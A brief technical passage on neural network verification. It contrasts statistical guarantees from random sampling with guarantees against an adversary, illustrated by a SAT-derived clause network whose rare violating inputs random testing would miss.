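Allowing rare violations avoids every bound on proof size. If about 138,000 random inputs show no violation, a user can conclude with an error probability of one in a million that violations make up less than 0.01% of the box. The number of samples does not depend on the network's size. But as Anderson and colleagues point out, guarantees for random inputs are weaker than guarantees against an adversary. If a formula with 100 variables has exactly one satisfying assignment, the violating inputs of its clause network fill at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the box. Random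 testing would almost certainly miss them, but anyone who knows the assignment can write down a violating input.
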